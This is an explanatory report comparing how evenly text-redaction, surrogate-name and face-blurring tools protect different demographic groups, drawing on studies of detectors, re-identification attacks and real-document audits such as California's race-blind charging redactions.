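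This method can work well. Ji and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which expert readers searched for the real items left in text treated this way. On average, the readers found only 26.8% of them, and 62.8% of the items they picked out were not leaks.

Tools that replace real names with fake ones usually give each person the same fake name throughout a document. This keeps the text readable, but if the tool misses one mention and a patient appears as Sara 20 times and as Sandy once, the real name stands out. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, tested a version that draws a new fake name about half the time and otherwise repeats the last one. Six mentions of Sandy might then become Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria. One or two missed mentions of Sandy would be hard to notice, because Maria appears three times.

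The researchers counted a document as leaking if the real item appeared more often than the most repeated fake one. They simulated misses in hospital records averaging 388 sensitive items per document, including phone and record numbers as well as patients' names. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the share of leaking documents fell from 27.1% with consistent replacement to 0.1% with the new method. With a miss rate of 5%, it fell from 94.2% to 57.7%. (The paper's abstract gives 0.5% for the second comparison, but the range it states and Ji and colleagues' account both point to 5%.)

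The simulation placed misses at random, but real misses cluster on particular names. If a tool never recognizes "An" as a name, it leaves every mention of a person called An in place and adds no fake names for her. The method therefore gives the least help to people whose names the tool misses most often.

The choice of fake names can also put some groups at greater risk. Osborne and colleagues' measure depends on how often a name appears, and ignores what kind of name it is. If nearly all the fake names are Smith and Miller, a Nguyen left in the text is probably real. The chance that a visible name from group g is real is:

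chance = (p × m_g) / (p × m_g + q × (1 − m))

Here p is the group's share of the real name mentions and m_g is the tool's miss rate for that group. The group's share of the fake names is q, and m is the overall miss rate. Suppose a tool misses 10% of the names of a minority that accounts for 10% of the mentions, and 5% of everyone else's. The overall miss rate is then 5.5%, and the result depends heavily on the fake names:

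| Minority share of fake names | Chance that a visible minority name is real | Chance that any other visible name is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 51.4% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 18% | 5.6% | 5.5% |

The argument that missed minority names stand out is therefore arithmetically correct, provided readers can recognize the group from the name. This can happen even if the tool misses names at the same rate in every group. If it missed 5% of every group's names and 1% of the fake names came from the minority, a visible minority name would be real about 34% of the time.

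Nobody appears to have measured whether readers or attackers pick out leaked names from some groups more often than others. The 26.8% in the 2020 experiment is an average over all leaked items, and Osborne and colleagues' simulation does not distinguish between groups. A simple, direct test would be to leave equal numbers of names from each group in treated records and compare how often readers pick them out.

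Hospitals and researchers choose fake names in different ways, and some methods look vulnerable. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a replacement system that was "gender aware but not ethnicity aware" when the paper was written. For Dutch medical records, *Comparing Rule-based, Feature-based and Deep Neural Methods for De-identification* (2020) drew replacements from the 10,000 most common names, so a rare surname that the tool missed would have few similar names around it. A review, *Automatic end-to-end De-identification* (2019), lists methods that match the original name's frequency, or its type and sex. The clinical dataset in *SHIELD* (2026) uses "credible surrogate names of the same form", which could mean the same initials and word order but not the same origin. Osborne and colleagues report that a commercial system from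 nference does adjust for ethnicity.

Matching each fake name to the patient's ethnicity reveals which group the patient probably belongs to. The formula depends on the overall mix of fake names, so a tool could avoid this by drawing them at random from a pool that resembles the patient population, or from one with extra names from the groups the tool misses most. Some records will then look odd, such as one for a patient called Greta who needs a Vietnamese interpreter, and an attentive reader may recognize those names as fake.

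Fake names may also be too easy for software to recognize. Osborne and colleagues took theirs from Faker, a free program with public name lists, so an attacker could check which names are not on them. They plan to let users supply private lists instead. Bao and colleagues, who work for a company that sells replacement software, found that detectors caught Faker's invented details slightly more often than the real ones. Presidio, for example, found 78.9% of the invented details and 75.9% of the real ones. An attacker could run a detector over the released text and examine whatever it misses.

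That clue seems weak when the attacker's detector differs from the original one. The 11 detectors in Bao and colleagues' test found 79.1% of the names that the company's software had chosen to replace and 72.3% of those it had left in place. An attacker who can imitate the original tool is more dangerous, because the imitation is likely to miss the same names.

Replacing text also makes over-redaction harder to spot than blacking it out, which at least shows the reader that something is missing. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, Presidio flagged "Jesus Christ" in a student essay as personal data, and after replacement the essay described Nazareth as the home town of Elias Carson.

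## Do face-blurring tools hide every face equally well?

Like a text redaction tool, a face-blurring tool can fail in two ways. Its detector can miss a face, or the blur can leave enough detail for someone to recognize the person. The evidence on missed faces is fairly strong. Older detectors miss dark-skinned people far more often than light-skinned people, though some newer ones miss hardly anyone in clear, posed pictures. Fewer studies have tested the blurring itself, and their results differ on which groups it protects least.

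### Skin lightness and missed faces

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks that companies were preparing to deploy widely to identify travellers. Each kiosk had to find the face of the person in front of it and take a usable photo. The 624 volunteers each tried both kiosks. The researchers recorded each person's age, sex, height, self-reported race, and any glasses or head coverings, and measured skin lightness at both temples with a colour meter.

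System A failed to get a usable photo of two volunteers, and System B failed with 44, or 7%. System B finds faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free image-processing library whose Python package gets more than half a million downloads a day. To check whether that method caused System B's failures, the researchers tested it, a detector from Dlib (another free library) and a neural network on the photos that System A had taken. They also tested all three on posed photos, in which the volunteers faced the camera against a grey background without glasses or hats.

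The table gives the percentage of faces that each detector missed. The last two columns are estimates for people with the lightest and darkest skin in the sample, with other factors held constant.

| Detector | Posed photos | Kiosk photos | Kiosk photos, lightest skin | Kiosk photos, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 0.32 | 8.36 | 0.28 | 24.34 |
| Dlib, older method | 0.00 | 4.02 | 0.32 | 5.91 |
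| Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | no misses | no misses |

The estimates come from a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a miss (the logarithm of the chance of a miss divided by the chance of a detection). For OpenCV the fitted equation is:

log-odds of a miss = −4.00 − 1.00 × lightness + 1.46 × head covering + 2.00 × glasses

Lightness is measured in standard deviations above or below the average volunteer, and the other two factors are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The darkest skin in the sample was 2.87 standard deviations below average, which gives log-odds of −1.13, or a 24% chance of a miss. The lightest was 1.89 above average, which gives a 0.28% chance. For the same two people wearing glasses, the equation gives about 70% and 2%.

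The 24.34% figure is an estimate at the edge of the data, with a standard error of eight points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. It also comes from a reconstruction of the problem that used OpenCV's detector on System A's photos. For System B as the volunteers used it, the same kind of model gives 8.03% for the darkest skin and 0.45% for the lightest.

Race alone predicted failures less well than skin lightness. System B failed with 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of White ones, but with 17.7% of people in the darkest band of measured skin and none in the lightest. The researchers started with all seven characteristics and kept only those that improved the model enough to justify the added complexity, which left skin lightness in and race out. This makes sense, because a detector receives only pixels. Cook and colleagues suspect that skin lightness matters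 because it affects what the camera records. The comparison slightly disadvantaged race, though. Small numbers forced the researchers to merge everyone who was neither Black nor White into one group, and the selection method penalizes each extra parameter. A three-way race variable needs two.

OpenCV's older method checks an image for fixed patterns of light and dark, such as a band across the eyes that is darker than the cheeks below. These contrasts shrink when a camera underexposes a dark face, which would explain the misses. The neural network learned what to look for from many example faces. OpenCV can run its files, which come from a collection last updated in 2018, so a free replacement for the older method had existed for years.

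The gap did not appear in the posed photos, where OpenCV missed only two of 624 faces. A developer who tested only on such photos would not have found the gap. Testing on mostly light-skinned people would also hide it, because the few failures would barely change the average.

Cook and colleagues tested face detection for identity checks, where staff have to check a traveller by hand if the software misses their face. None of the software they tested blurs faces, but a blurring tool built on the same OpenCV or Dlib detector would leave the same faces visible.

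### Bad light, age, sex and training data

Kiosk photos show one person looking at a camera from close by, while street footage is much lower in quality. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested face detectors on degraded images in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They made 75 damaged versions of each of 66,662 pictures from four collections, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and digital noise, at five levels of severity. They ran more than five million images through commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and three academic ones.

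Detection suffered most for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or stood in dim light. These gaps were generally as large in the companies' products as in the academic models. The age and gender results come from all four collections, but only one, a set of videos of actors, had ratings of skin type and lighting.

None of the image collections had every face labeled, so Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's output on the undamaged picture as correct. Their scores therefore measure how easily damage to a picture disrupts a detector, and give little information about how many faces it misses in undamaged pictures. If a detector never finds a certain face, the benchmark records no error for it, which could hide part of a gap between groups. Like the kiosk study, this one tested face detection, not a blurring product.

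Training data is a likely cause, as it is for names. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) added labels for perceived ethnicity and sex to 16,256 faces from a standard detection benchmark, about 71% of them White. The researchers trained a YOLOv5 detector on these pictures, then retrained it several times, leaving out one group each time. The detector found a noticeably smaller share of Black faces than of other faces, and leaving out Black faces widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other ethnic group. The researchers had already removed pictures with tiny, very blurred or heavily covered faces, so these don't explain the result. However, a single person assigned all the labels.

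Other face collections have the same imbalance. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit that used software to estimate skin tones in several popular collections. None had a substantial share of the five darkest tones on the ten-tone Monk scale, not even those designed for fairness testing. Better training can help. In *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018), every commercial detector tested on computer-generated faces missed darker faces more often, but IBM's was the least skewed. The researchers think this was because IBM had improved its system after an earlier audit found it was biased.

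The evidence on sex is less settled. Moussi and colleagues cite one earlier study in which detectors did better on women and another in which they did better on men. A Sony AI benchmark, described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial explanation. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave consent and reported their own ancestry and pronouns. Detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For RetinaFace, a popular academic detector, one significant reason was a lack of visible hair. The men without visible hair were often bald, while the women usually wore close-fitting headwear that left a clear outline of the face.

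The Sony benchmark also shows that a gap found in one detector may not carry over to another. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest of six skin types. MTCNN, another common detector, did best on women of African ancestry with the same skin type, and worst on men of European ancestry with medium-dark skin. The comparison included only groups with at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons. Still, which of many small groups ranks best or worst depends partly on chance, so the reversal between detectors is more informative than the exact groups.

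### Tests of an actual blurring tool

Meta built EgoBlur to hide the faces of bystanders in video from its Aria research glasses, and it is one of the few blurring tools with published results by group. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) compares the tool's detector with RetinaFace and with MediaPipe, a fast Google detector, on two sets of video. One is Casual Conversations v2, a collection in which paid participants speak to a camera, with 259,656 labelled faces. The other was recorded with the glasses and has 23,242 labelled faces. The table gives the percentage of faces missed.

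| Video | MediaPipe | RetinaFace | EgoBlur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, lightest Monk tone (1) | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Conversations, middle tone (5) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Conversations, darkest tone (10) | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Glasses, colour camera, all faces | 46.7 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Glasses, colour camera, too dark | 89.1 | 18.2 | 14.6 |
| Glasses, colour camera, face partly cut off | 94.1 | 63.0 | 57.0 |

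On the conversation videos, EgoBlur missed between 0.1% and 0.3% of faces at every skin tone. It missed at most 1% of faces for every gender, age group and country, and the highest rate, for Vietnam, is based on only 392 faces. MediaPipe missed nearly four times as many faces at the darkest tone as at the middle one, so a weaker detector can perform unevenly even on these easy videos.

The portraits are an easy test. Xiang and colleagues say they show people facing the camera, mostly indoors, with only the head and shoulders in view. EgoBlur's miss rate was about 30 times as high on colour video from the smart glasses, and that footage had no labels for skin tone, gender or ancestry. Raina and colleagues report that performance on it was consistent across all groups, but those groups are conditions such as poor light and glasses, and recall ranged from 43% to 96%. OpenCV showed no gap in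 posed photos but a very large one at the kiosk. EgoBlur could likewise have a gap in dark street scenes that its portrait results would not reveal.

Meta has since released a second version and retrained its face detector on 250,000 images, 160,000 of them from the newer glasses. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* page, the company evaluated it using participants' self-reported skin tone, gender, age and country, but the page gives no results for any group.

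No public audit appears to report miss rates by group for the software that police departments use on body-camera video or that companies use on street images. Police software usually leaves the final decision to a person. One vendor told Police Magazine that its program marks everything that may need hiding, and the user only has to "check or uncheck" each item. As with names, a reviewer who only checks marked items will not catch a face the software missed.

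### Faces that the tool did hide

Even after a tool finds and blurs a face, someone may still be able to recognize it. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes neural networks trained on faces blurred by YouTube's tool. The networks picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 1 in 40 by guessing. The experiment did not compare groups.

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of disguising a face in more than 500 experiments, using collections with equal numbers of people from each group. It simulated two kinds of attack. In a one-to-one check, the attacker has the original photo and uses a recognition program to test whether the disguised face belongs to the same person. In a search, the attacker knows which method produced the disguise, applies it to photos of many known people and trains a classifier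 to tell them apart. The table shows how often each disguise withstood each attack, in percent. The search figures assume that the attacker also knows the person's race and gender.

| Method | What it does | One-to-one check | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | Replaces each block with its average colour | 93 | 96 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | Generates a new face | 76 | 94 |
| DeepPrivacy | Generates a new face, older version | 69.5 | 94 |
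| DP-Snow | Turns random pixels grey | 58 | 73 |
| K-Same | Averages the face with similar ones | 42 | 93 |
| CIAGAN | Generates a new face | 39.4 | 97 |
| Fawkes | Makes changes that people can barely see | 2 | 31 |

Recognition software confirmed only 83% of true matches even on untouched photos, so it would have missed some of the disguised faces without the disguise. The researchers did not test Gaussian blur, the method that EgoBlur and many other tools use.

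To compare groups, the researchers divided one group's success rate by another's and called the result biased if it fell below 1 minus a margin, which they set between 0.02 and 0.2. In the one-to-one checks with ArcFace, a strong recognition model, Black men were usually among the least protected, and so were Asian people in one of the collections. Pixelation had the fewest gaps between groups. With Face++, a commercial recognition service, White people were the least protected and Asian people the most. How well a disguise protects a group therefore depends on the attacker's software.

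It is hard to tell how large these gaps are because the paper mostly reports which groups fell outside the margin and leaves many of the underlying rates to an online repository. A ratio of success rates also understates gaps when protection is good, as with names. Success rates of 98% and 94% would pass a margin of 0.05, although the second group would be exposed three times as often.

The tool CIAGAN returned no picture for 15% of faces, and Fawkes returned none for 28%. Both failed disproportionately on Asian women and Black men. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues attribute these failures to the detectors that the tools use to find a face before disguising it. That is plausible for CIAGAN, which uses the Dlib detector. But Fawkes uses MTCNN, which found nearly every face when the researchers tested it separately, so something else must also have contributed to its failures.

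Face replacement may also change a person's apparent race. Software that classifies faces by race gave the generated face the same label as the original only about half the time, least often for Black people and most often for White women. Using such a tool on a photo of a crowd may hide everyone's identity but also make the crowd look whiter than it was.

Other tests have had mixed results. In an experiment reported in *Fairly Private* (2023), the median blur needed to defeat a recognition program, relative to face size, was 0.133 for white people and 0.109 for non-white people, so the same blur would have protected non-white people slightly better. The likely reason is that the program used face-processing software trained on mostly white faces and recognized others less well even before blurring. An attacker whose program recognized different groups more equally would remove that advantage.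 In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on nearly 100,000 images from a demographically balanced benchmark. Their overall score was highest for East Asian faces and lowest for Black faces, but it combines privacy with image quality and with how well traits such as age and expression survive, so a low score does not necessarily mean that people are easier to identify.

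Wei and colleagues also discarded every image in which their software found no face, so any gap in detection drops out of their results.

### Mistaken for someone else

A recognition program may mistake a blurred person for somebody else. In *On The Nature of Misidentification With Privacy Preserving Algorithms*, Noiret, Ravi and colleagues (2022) studied who people tend to be mistaken for. They used photos of 200 public figures, 168 of them white. To imitate an attacker with leaked pictures, they trained four kinds of classifier on clear photos, then used the classifiers to identify people in blurred or pixelated ones.

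When the program misidentified a blurred face, it still named someone of the same gender 89% of the time for men and 87% of the time for women, so blurring evidently leaves signs of gender visible.

The results for race are harder to interpret because the set had so few non-white people. When the program misidentified a blurred non-white person, it named a white person 54% of the time and another non-white person 46% of the time. But there were 168 white people to choose from and only 31 other non-white people, so on average each non-white person was about 4.6 times as likely to be named as each white person. With pixelation, the figure was about 2.2.

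The program also misidentified blurred white people, and when it did, each non-white person in the set was about twice as likely to be named as each other white person. Pixelation reversed this, and white people were then mistaken mostly for other white people. These errors harm people who may never have been near the camera. But the data included only 32 non-white people, so a few faces that attract many false matches could account for much of the pattern.

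Poor footage can have a similar effect without any blurring. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports tests of several recognition systems on synthetic faces. The groups hardly differed on passport photos. But on security-camera images, the systems wrongly matched different people two to three times as often as average when the faces were South or Southeast Asian, Indonesian or Afro-Caribbean, and almost never when they were European.

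### Many frames and several cameras

A video shows the same face hundreds of times, and a single clear frame can be enough to identify someone. As with names repeated in a document, the risk of exposure grows with each appearance. Ten seconds of video has about 300 frames. If misses were independent, a tool that missed 0.1% of faces would have a 26% chance of exposing a person in at least one frame, and a tool that missed 0.3% would have a 59% chance. Under that assumption, EgoBlur's tiny differences between skin tones on the conversation videos would become large differences in the chance of exposure. Real misses cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chances are probably lower.

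In *SoK*, a review of video anonymization, Amar, Moured and colleagues (2026) explain that an attacker can combine several camera views of one person into a more detailed description than any single view allows. A tool that blurs a face in one view but misses it in another has not protected the person. A tool that generates a different replacement face for each camera gives the attacker inconsistencies to exploit. Operating theatres, shops and self-driving cars all use several cameras at once, but the reviewers found only a handful of methods designed for multiple cameras.

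The review also notes that body shape, clothing, gait and surroundings remain when every face is covered. It does not compare groups, but the earlier point about small groups applies here too, since a sari or a turban narrows the search much more in a town where few people wear one. Blurring a face does not hide a person's apparent ethnicity either. *GeoBiaset* (2026) edited people of different apparent ethnicities into photographs and had software guess where each picture was taken. The added people made the guesses worse, and blurring their faces only partly reversed the effect. The paper concludes that skin outside the face, clothing and posture still influence the software.

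### Finding more of the faces

Replacing an old detector is the remedy with the best evidence. On Cook and colleagues' kiosk photos, the neural network found every face that OpenCV and Dlib had missed. With zero misses in 622 photos, the true overall miss rate could still be up to about 0.5%, and it could be higher for people with very dark skin because there were far fewer of them. Even so, this is a large improvement on 24%.

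Adding a second detector can also catch faces that the first one misses. In the forensic study, the SCRFD detector found no face in 14.9% of images, and adding a second detector cut that to 3.4%. SCRFD also decides which faces to blur in the CommonPool image collection, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes. Lowering the minimum face size of another system in the forensic study cut its failures from 22% of images to 3.3%. Many of the missed faces were small ones in security footage, and a blurring tool for street video has to find small faces too.

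Lowering the decision threshold reduces missed faces, as it does missed names. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) also ran EgoBlur at a threshold of 0.5 because the tool missed many objects at its default of 0.9. But a lower threshold blurs more things that are not faces. The paper's own system ignores faces under eight pixels, and removing that limit caught a few more faces but produced about five times as many false detections. A needless blur over a distant shop sign may not matter much in a self-driving dataset, but in footage of people at work, one may hide the hands or the tool that the footage is supposed to show.

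Tracking faces across video frames keeps them blurred when detection briefly fails. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of video from cameras that workers wear, links detections of the same face across frames and extends the blur forward and backward in time. If the detector briefly loses a face as the worker's head turns, the neighbouring frames supply its position. *RoboCap-10k* also trains its own detector on about 1,000 hours of the footage, sampled across the countries where it was filmed. On the cameras nearest the worker's eyes, this detector found most of the faces in a test, while RetinaFace found fewer than 3%.

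Tracking needs at least one detection to start from, so if a detector misses some people in every frame because of their skin tone and the lighting, those people remain visible for the whole clip. Tracking could therefore lower the average miss rate and still widen the gap between groups. The RoboCap-10k results are not broken down by group, so they cannot show whether this happens.

A tool can detect and hide whole people instead of just faces, which also covers clothing and body shape. Person detectors seem to work more evenly across groups than face detectors. In *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark for computer vision, one detector missed 1.0% of people with the lightest skin and 1.8% of those with the darkest. A person counted as found if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half, so parts of the body could stay uncovered. When the required overlap was three-quarters,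 the miss rates were 6.7% and 9.9%.

The Sony benchmark found the opposite pattern, with better person detection for darker skin. For one detector, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone among people whose bodies were mostly in view, so the conflicting results probably have more to do with posture and obstructions than with skin tone. Person detection can also help find faces. The driving-data system estimates where a person's head is from the position of the body, which caught faces that its face detector had missed.

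Hiding the whole body destroys much more of the image than hiding only the face, so it doesn't work when the footage has to show what people did. It may be fine for bystanders. Xiang and colleagues had an image generator paint over bystanders in their own photos, then checked every image by hand, partly because automated tools can be biased. Checking by hand is feasible for 10,000 images, but hardly for every frame of a police department's video.

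Collecting more training pictures of the people whom detectors miss is an obvious step, but it takes some privacy from the people the software is meant to protect. Xiang and colleagues warn that it can add to the "hypervisibility" of marginalized groups. They suggest finding the specific feature that causes the errors and making the model robust to it. For RetinaFace, that might mean adding more pictures of bald men of any ancestry.

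### Can a missed face be an advantage?

Noiret and colleagues argue that not being identified is the better outcome under mass surveillance, although they note that most fairness research treats it as the bad one. A recognition system has to find a face before it can match it, so a camera with OpenCV's older detector would fail to identify many dark-skinned passers-by. People who distrust the camera's operator might reasonably prefer not to be identified.

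The effect of a missed face depends on who is using the detector. A missed face limits what someone using surveillance software can learn, but if a publisher's blurring tool misses a face, the video is released with that face visible. Neighbours, employers and abusive former partners can then recognize the person without any software.

Anyone who wants to use software can also choose a better detector than the publisher's. OpenCV's older method missed 52 faces in the kiosk photos, and the neural network found all 52. YouTube promoted its automatic face blurring in 2012 as a way to share protest footage without exposing the activists. If a tool like that misses one protester, only that person's face will be visible when a recognition program later searches the footage.

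## How do the tools perform on real documents?

Most tests of text redaction described so far used synthetic text or put chosen names into existing sentences. That makes groups easy to compare, but real files are longer and messier. Two studies counted the names that tools left in real documents, one in American police reports and the other in British reports of drug side effects. They give a much better idea of how often tools fail in practice, but neither can show whose names the tools miss.

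### Police reports in California

Since January 2025, California prosecutors have had to decide twice whether to charge someone. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), a prosecutor first reads a redacted version of the case and records only whether it should be charged. The same prosecutor then decides again from the full file and must explain any change. The redacted version leaves out names, stated race and skin colour, and offices may also remove indirect clues to race. The guidelines tell offices to validate redaction software before using it, but set no maximum error rate.

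Walia and colleagues built bc2 for this job. When they asked in early 2025, 29 of California's 58 counties were using it, 17 used something else, five were not complying and seven did not answer. To test it, they filed 819 public records requests and collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states. They checked 1,067 of these and counted the missed items. They left out narratives shorter than 250 words, which often contain no names, and reports that an agency had already partly redacted, because including either would have made any tool look better than it is.

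The table gives the percentage of narratives that still had at least one item of each type after redaction.

| Tool | Name | Stated race | Physical description | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 97.8 |
| Presidio | 71.3 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 94.8 |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6 | 25.3 | 22.6 | 88.0 |
| GABRIEL, running on GPT-5.4 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 53.3 |
| bc1, the 2019 forerunner of bc2 | 95.5 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 85.1 |
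| bc2, first version | 11.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 21.6 |
| bc2, revised version | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

Only the name column allows a fair comparison, because Presidio, Privacy Filter and GABRIEL (OpenAI software with a function that replaces names) are not designed to remove everything in the other columns.

The researchers built the winning tool, bc2, and improved it on the same narratives they scored it on. After finding that it often missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, they rewrote its instructions. They acknowledge that this may make the 2.1% too low. The first version's 11.1% is a fairer comparison with the other tools, and it is still half of GABRIEL's, although bc2 ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Privacy Filter was not tuned this way. OpenAI reports that training it on a tenth of a set of synthetic legal and medical questions raised its recall on that set from 0.795 to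 0.960, so a version trained on police reports would probably leak much less.

The old bc1 did badly because it relied on lists of local streets and neighbourhoods and needed adapting to each jurisdiction, which the researchers did not attempt for 88 of them.

### Who checked the redactions?

Nobody could read 1,067 long narratives again for every tool and every revision. The researchers had GPT-5.5 look for missed items, with separate instructions for names, race, physical descriptions and locations. A language model can overlook the same names as the tool it is grading, so a person also labelled a random sample of 103 documents. In outline, the correction works like this:

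corrected leak rate = grader's leak rate + weighted average of (human label − grader's label)

A label is 1 for a leak and 0 for none. If the grader reports leaks in 10% of documents, and the human labels show that 4% of all documents were false alarms, the corrected rate is 6%. The weights adjust for uneven sampling, since the reviewer read a much larger share of the short documents than of the long ones.

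Only 25 of the 103 human-reviewed documents had 250 words or more, and probably only about ten of those belong to the 1,067 narratives in the table. Ten documents are too few to distinguish a true leak rate of 2% from one of 10%. The reviewer gave four labels to each original text and four to one redacted version, presumably bc2's, so the figures for the other tools seem to rest on the grader alone. Grader errors might change the 2.1% a good deal, but they could hardly explain the gap between 2.1% and 66.6%.

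The definition of a missed name matters more. The grader counted police officers' names, which bc2 is instructed to remove. Privacy Filter looks for private people's names, so it may leave "Sgt. Smith" in place by design. Officers' names appear throughout police narratives and could account for much of the 66.6%. The grader marked these names separately, so the researchers could calculate a rate without them, but they published only the combined rate.

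### How 98% recall can leave names in two-thirds of documents

OpenAI's headline recall of 98% for Privacy Filter and the 66.6% can both be right, mainly because they count different things.

OpenAI counted fragments of words. If a tool misses 2% of fragments independently, a document with about 55 name fragments has a two-thirds chance of at least one leak, by the earlier formula for repeated mentions. Real misses cluster, so a document would need more than 55 fragments to reach that leak rate through repetition alone. The police reports average 23 pages, and although the narrative is only part of each, it usually names several people many times.

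The 98% also combines every type of personal data. An account number or email address breaks into many fragments and a short name into one or two, so names have little effect on the total. Names are also harder to find. Uppala scored the filter across five English test sets, and its average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for people's names.

Test sentences are also often easier to redact than police prose. In OpenAI's own experiments, the filter caught nearly every name that came right after a clue, but only 88.5% of names with no clue. OpenAI says the filter may miss initials and names with titles, both of which are common in police reports. In Uppala's test on financial documents, the filter's recall for all personal data was only 0.49, because it caught formatted account numbers but missed details in running text, such as an employer's name. OpenAI recommends human review for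 legal and government work.

### What prosecutors noticed

California offices have to record why a race-blind review failed, and these records provide a second estimate of how often bc2 misses something. Walia and colleagues report that participating offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports bc2 processed in 2025.

That figure is probably too low. It matches 1,138 failures divided by about 163,000 reports, but more than half of those reports came from Los Angeles, for which the paper lists no failure counts. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. Rates also vary between counties far more than one piece of software could explain. Contra Costa cited missed redactions in 3.8% of its referrals and San Luis Obispo in 0.02%, which suggests that some offices check more carefully or keep better records than others. Prosecutors may also read past a missed name without reporting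 it.

Offices recorded about 3,700 failures because the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information elsewhere, three times as many as missed redactions caused.

### What a reader can still guess

Walia and colleagues estimated how well a prosecutor could still guess someone's race after redaction, using 1,445 reports that each had a single arrestee whose race was recorded. They asked another language model, Grok 4.3, to rate many kinds of clue in each narrative, including names, hair, neighbourhood, way of speaking, religion, clothing, job and housing. The ratings ran from 0 to 100, according to how strongly the clue suggested that the person was not White. A statistical model then predicted the person's race from the ratings. The researchers imitated a redaction rule by leaving out the ratings for whatever that rule removes.

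The measure of success was AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that the model rates a non-White arrestee as more likely to be non-White than a White arrestee from the same county. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Clues available to the model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 | 0.722–0.866 |
| What state rules leave in | 0.702 | 0.659–0.726 |
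| What bc2's rules leave in | 0.627 | 0.579–0.664 |
| Only the alleged offence, county and similar basics | 0.529 | 0.501–0.587 |

When redaction follows the state's rules perfectly, the model still ranks seven pairs in ten correctly (0.702). The last row (0.529) is the practical floor, because a prosecutor has to know the county and the alleged offence. Using bc2's rules, which also cover locations, hair and eye colour, lowers the figure from 0.702 to 0.627. That closes 43% of the distance between the state's rules and the floor, which is the reduction mentioned earlier. About a third of the distance between the full report and the floor still remains.

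These figures describe ideal redaction, since the researchers removed ratings rather than words. They could overstate how much information about race survives, because Grok read the whole narrative while rating each kind of clue, and a stated race may have influenced its rating of someone's speech. They could also be too low if experienced local prosecutors notice things that a language model does not. In *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), an expert read bc1-redacted reports from one county and estimated whether a Black person was involved. The expert's AUC was 0.70, against 0.63 for a model that knew only the alleged offences. The task and the tool were different, so the 0.70 is not directly comparable with the 0.627.

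An average also hides how unevenly the clues are spread across reports. The model's confidence in its answer was above 90% for 532 of the unredacted reports. Removing everything bc2 targets left it above 90% for 172 of them. Walia and colleagues argue that prosecutors need some of the remaining clues, such as a victim's exact words in African-American Vernacular English. Other clues are weakened but not removed. bc2 replaces "dos cervezas" with "two beers" and labels it as a translation, which hides the language but still indicates that someone was not speaking English. In a county where nearly all the non-English speakers come from one country, the label reveals almost as much as naming the country would. Redaction therefore protects people least when their speech, religion or social ties set them apart, even if the tool makes no mistakes.

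A prosecutor in a county where most arrestees belong to one group can also make a good guess at an arrestee's group before reading the file. Walia and colleagues raise the possibility that such a prosecutor will assume everyone in the redacted files belongs to that group and treat them all more harshly.

The study is not informative about smaller groups. In this part of it, 54.7% of arrestees were White, 36.1% Black and 9.2% of Asian, Hispanic or other descent. The AUC mostly measures how well the model separates White from Black arrestees, so redacted reports could expose Hispanic or Asian people much more often without noticeably changing the AUC.

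Medical text has the same weakness. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes a simple classifier that predicted patients' race better than chance from the words in computer-generated hospital summaries, although the summaries rarely mentioned race. The paper suggests that patients' other illnesses, medications and social history revealed it. *Beyond De-Identification* (2025) gives an example of the details that can remain after names and addresses are removed: a 33-year-old man admitted at 12:20 after a motor accident.

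Walia and colleagues do not report missed names by the race of the person named. They could probably do so for arrestees, since they had extracted many arrestees' race and the grader recorded each missed name and that person's role in the case. Presidio and Privacy Filter each left names in more than 700 narratives, but bc2 left them in only about 22, too few to compare groups.

### Reports of drug side effects

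In Britain, patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) trained a BERT model to remove names from these reports and tested it on 5,042 real, randomly chosen ones. The results predate the current generation of tools.

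Of the 5,042 reports, only 71 contained a name. The model left at least part of a name in 13 of those 71 (18%), or 0.3% of all reports. A publisher could truthfully quote either percentage, but the 18% figure describes the risk to people named in the reports.

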